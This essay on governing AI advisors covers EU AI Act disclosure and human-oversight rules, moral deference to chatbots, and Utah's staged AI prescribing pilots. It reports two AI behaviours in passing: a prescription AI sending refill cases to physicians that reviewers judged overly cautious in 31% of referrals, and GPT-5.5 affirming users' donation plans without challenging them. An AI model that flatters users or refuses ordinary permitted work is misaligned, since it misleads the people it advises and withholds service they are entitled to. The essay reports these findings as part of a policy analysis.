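Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 did not change when the EU postponed some of the Act's other duties. Utah has a similar requirement in one of its medical pilots, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

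If disclosure is meant to make people more careful, it has to change what they do as well as what they think of the advisor. Labels lower ratings, and in the experiment with The Ethicist's columns, people chose the AI's answer as the more useful one about seven percentage points less often when it was labeled. But in most experiments that presented the same moral advice under two labels, the label made no detectable difference to people's judgments, though small effects could have been missed. Regulators therefore have little evidence that the words "written by AI" will protect people from bad advice.

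A label could even do some harm by discouraging people from asking an AI whose advice would have helped them, and it may do little for those who have already read bad advice. Someone who can't afford a doctor, for example, could miss out on a sound answer because of the label.

The best argument for disclosing that advice comes from an AI is that people have reasons to want to know, whether or not it changes their decisions. They may want to know who will be held responsible for a mistake. They also need to know the source to judge how much its agreement should count, since agreement from a chatbot that sides with most users is weaker evidence than agreement from a blunt friend.

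Labeling advice as "AI" gives people too little information to calibrate their trust, because the term covers both systems that guess when they don't know and systems that decline to answer. People largely ignored moral advice from a convicted criminal, so information about a source can reduce its influence when it identifies a specific fault. A label could include how often the system has been wrong on similar questions. To test this, researchers could give people correct and incorrect advice with no label, a plain AI label or an error rate, then record their trust and how often they accept each kind of advice.

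### Keeping a human as the final decider

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system recommends decisions.

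These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and assisting judges. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. High-risk systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A general chatbot that someone consults at home would probably not count as high-risk, so the daughter would have to oversee it herself.

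The case for a human decider assumes that she will reverse the AI's mistakes without also reversing too many of its correct recommendations. This is harder than it sounds when the AI is usually right. Suppose a program chooses between two options and is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. An overseer who reverses half of its 50 errors gains 25 correct decisions. She loses the whole gain if she also reverses 25 of the 950 correct recommendations, which is only 2.6% of them. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she improves on a program with accuracy *a* only if:

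chance of reversing a wrong recommendation / chance of reversing a right one > a / (1 − a)

This ratio has to exceed 4 for a program that is right 80% of the time, and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. An overseer who was good enough for an early version of a program may therefore worsen the results of a later, more accurate version.

The evidence on whether real overseers manage this is mixed. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow faulty scores, but most judges who overrode bail recommendations did worse than the algorithm. The overseers who did well seem to have used information that the program lacked.

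This points to a gap in Article 14. An overseer could meet every item on its list, including understanding the system, knowing about automation bias and having the authority to override, and still see only the program's output and the data behind it. She would have no way to tell which recommendations to override. Knowing about the bias is also a weak protection, since physicians with AI training still did worse when an LLM's advice contained errors. Article 26, which starts on the same dates, adds that employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would help more to require that overseers have independent information and enough time to use it, and that they record their own judgment before seeing the recommendation.

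Critics can object that an overseer without these things is worse than none, because she lowers accuracy and then takes the blame. The usual reply is that she serves a purpose besides accuracy, since a defendant or a patient's family can ask a person to explain a decision and hold that person to account. This is a good reason to have her, but an institution that relies on it should not also claim that she catches errors. It can test whether she does by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows are wrong, with safeguards to prevent harm.

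The ventilator decision suits human oversight better than many others because the doctor has examined the father and the daughter knows how he talked about illness. A chatbot has neither kind of information unless someone types it in.

### Offering reasons or questions instead of verdicts

Philosophers who favour artificial moral advisors disagree about how much the advisor should decide. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would tell users which option their own principles support. They compare it to an "ideal observer", an imagined judge who is well informed and free of bias. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) proposed a Socratic assistant that would question users about their facts, concepts and logic, and leave the conclusion to them. Dietrich (2001), cited by Landes and colleagues, would let machines take over moral decisions completely.

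The case for AI advisors starts from the weaknesses of human judgment. People favour their friends, overlook consequences and reason badly when tired. A program is available at any hour, could consider more consequences than a person, and has no personal ties to anyone involved. If it reduced even a few common biases, many decisions might improve.

#### The case against moral deference

The main objection is that people might defer to the advice without understanding the reasons for it. Most people see nothing wrong with believing a physicist about the phases of matter without checking, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Robert Howell illustrated the problem in 2014 with an imaginary online service called Google Morals, which gives reliable moral advice. Someone who always followed its advice might act rightly,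 but her actions would not express good character, because she would not see for herself what made them right.

Alison Hills similarly argues that deference limits moral growth. Someone who accepts a verdict about one promise without understanding why it matters must ask again about the next. Shannon Vallor worries that because people learn moral judgment by practising it, they may lose the skill if they hand the practice to machines. Landes and colleagues think deference to LLMs is especially inappropriate because they see LLMs as producing text from statistical patterns without any commitment to truth.

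These arguments are strongest for decisions that mainly affect the person making them, and weaker when a mistake would harm someone else. If the daughter has good reason to think an advisor judges such cases better than she does, her father's interest in the right decision may outweigh her own interest in moral growth. She could also defer in part, by treating the advisor's opinion as one consideration among several.

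#### Whether a machine can have moral authority

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) makes a different argument, which would rule out even partial deference to AI. Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, an essay by the ethicist Nikolaj Møller, sets it out in three steps. People should follow moral advice only from a moral authority. To recognise one, they have to see that the advisor is wise, compassionate and trustworthy. They can see this only through body language, facial expressions and tone of voice, which AI lacks.

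Møller rejects each step with a counterexample. Readers judge an author's wisdom from a book without seeing the author's face. Someone can learn from a trusted friend that a stranger gives good moral advice. A shy man with excellent judgment can be worth following even if he would never speak with authority. Møller concludes that what matters is whether the advisor is a better judge than the person asking, and suggests looking for relevant moral experience and freedom from distorting influences. In 2022, he thought no AI application had these credentials.

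The counterexample about books is convincing, and AI systems with voices and faces now further weaken the last step of Sparrow's argument. But Møller's standard is hard for a user to apply. In his example, an app tells a couple not to have a child, and they would need some way to know that the app's judgment is better than theirs. The experiments suggest that people in this position would judge the app largely by whether they agree with it.

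#### Whether reasons help

Giving people reasons for advice seems to let them avoid simply deferring to the advisor. A person who examines an argument and finds it sound is using her own judgment, so it hardly matters whether the source was reliable or even sincere. The proposal to give reasons therefore assumes that people will weigh them.

The experiments give this assumption only limited support. Absurd reasons made advice backfire, so people noticed at least the worst ones, but good reasons persuaded people at most slightly more than no reasons did. People may accept a verdict and only skim the argument for it. Simply adding reasons to recommendations, as chatbots already do, therefore seems unlikely to prevent deference.

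Advice that leaves out the verdict is more promising but largely untested. The experiments on written moral advice all included a recommendation, so they can't show how people use reasons alone or a set of questions. Researchers could compare these formats with a plain verdict, then give participants a new dilemma that depends on the same consideration. If people had understood the reasons, they should explain their answer to the new case better.

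An advisor that gives no verdict can still steer people through the choice of questions. A chatbot that asks a patient's daughter what her father would have wanted directs her towards a different answer than one that asks how many other patients need his bed. This influence may be harder to notice than an open recommendation. Offering the best reasons on both sides would reduce the problem, but the advisor would still decide which reasons are best.

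Some people also want an answer. Readers preferred Appiah when he said plainly what to do and the AI stayed abstract. An advisor could reasonably compromise by asking for the person's own view first, raising what she may have missed, and then giving a recommendation if she still wants one. This order would at least let her see whether the advice had changed her mind.

### Widening an advisor's role in stages

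People don't seem to track an advisor's record well. A chatbot that had just given ridiculous advice remained about as persuasive as one that had given useful advice. This is an argument for having an institution keep the record instead, and for giving an AI more independence only as that record grows.

Utah began a trial of this kind on October 5, 2026. An AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments, such as creams, to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne. The trial lasts a year, and a physician's role shrinks as it proceeds.

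The table's last column shows how common serious errors could still be if reviewers had found none by the end of the stage. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. The calculation assumes that each patient has one prescription and that reviewers notice every serious error.

| Stage | Physician review | Serious errors could still affect |
|---|---|---|
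| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient receives it | Up to 3% of patients |
| Up to the 500th patient | Daily, after the AI has issued the prescription | Up to 0.6% of patients |
| Later patients | A weekly sample, after the fact | Depends on the size of the sample |

These limits are probably tolerable for acne cream but would not be for a drug that could kill, because an error affecting one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The number of cases in each stage should therefore depend on how much harm an error could do. Sampling also slows the discovery of new problems. If reviewers checked one case in ten, an error would occur ten times on average before they saw it.

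For the first 100 patients, the AI advises a physician, who decides. After that, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and the physician can only correct them later.

#### What an earlier pilot found

An older Utah pilot provides an example of such a record. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

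This means that in about 6% of all cases, the AI would have renewed a prescription when the first physician wanted more information, and in about 9% it would have referred the case unnecessarily. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. That could reduce unnecessary referrals but also let through more renewals that needed a closer look. In ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the state's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

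The results also show that at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals, a more favorable figure. But a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the approval rate.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety. Physicians who see an AI's recommendation before making up their minds may agree partly because they have seen it. They also judged the renewals on information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a symptom and the AI never asked, the file would look fine to everyone. The headache and bleeding cases in the British experiment with LLMs suggest this is a real danger. A better record would include some patients whom a physician had interviewed separately, without knowing the AI's recommendation.

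#### Who judges the record

Doctronic's own physicians supplied these data. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and noted that it could change or cancel the pilot if the pilot did not meet safety benchmarks. The office has since begun an independent review. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and the pilot has removed one drug from its list.

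In its complaint, the board identified the main weakness of a staged approach. The company gains from moving to the next stage, and an office that promotes AI pilots may want them to succeed. Staging protects patients only if someone independent decides whether the record is good enough, preferably against a standard known in advance. State permission may also not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the Nolla system needs approval as a medical device.

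Permission can also raise patients' trust by itself. To prevent this, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that it is not an endorsement and bars Nolla from implying one in its advertising. The agreement also prohibits the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes, which gives the company a reason to be careful even when no physician is checking the output.

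Introducing AI advisors in stages would be much harder for moral advice. An institution could record how often an advisor gets facts wrong or contradicts itself, but not how often it was right about turning off a ventilator. Agreement with a panel of ethicists would mostly show that the advisor shared the panel's views. A hospital could still expand a chatbot's role by task, first letting it explain a prognosis and later letting it list the considerations on each side of a decision. But the hospital would have no record of correct moral judgments to justify then letting the chatbot recommend a decision.

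### One advisor for millions of people

Developers currently decide for themselves how their chatbots should handle moral questions. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, the model should treat ethics as an open subject instead of adopting one fixed framework. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. It should also avoid giving deliberately vague answers to placate people. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the company's models should explain the relevant ethical traditions on many moral questions, but state clearly that violations of basic human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. They should also avoid flattering users.

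Both sets of rules lean towards offering reasons rather than verdicts. But the rules describe what the companies want, and the models may behave differently. In the donation experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 affirmed participants' plans in most conversations and never openly challenged them.

Another reason for restraint, according to Anthropic, is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect a whole society. Friends and priests influence people too, but much of their influence cancels out because they disagree with one another, while a single chatbot's influence would not.

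The early experiments on favouring a friend over a stranger give a rough idea of the size of this effect. When an algorithm that imitated impartial people called favouring the friend acceptable, 34% of participants favoured the friend, compared with 20% when it called this unacceptable. At those rates, 27% of a population would favour the friend if half heard each kind of advice, and the share would be seven points higher or lower if everyone heard the same advice. This is a modest shift in opinion from one piece of advice, and nobody knows whether years of advice would add to it or people would start to resist.

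Consistency and adaptability both seem desirable in an advisor, but each has a drawback. Consistency helps an individual user, but an advisor that gives everyone the same answer could narrow the range of opinion. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer every time researchers asked it directly how to divide the donation money, but it seems to have adapted its recommendation to each person in conversation. Adapting this way preserves differences between people, but partly by leaving each person with the opinion they started with.

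Several competing advisors with different moral outlooks might avoid both problems if people consulted more than one, but people might instead pick the one that agrees with them. Researchers could study this by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different outlooks for several months, then measuring how far their moral views had converged and how well they could explain those views.
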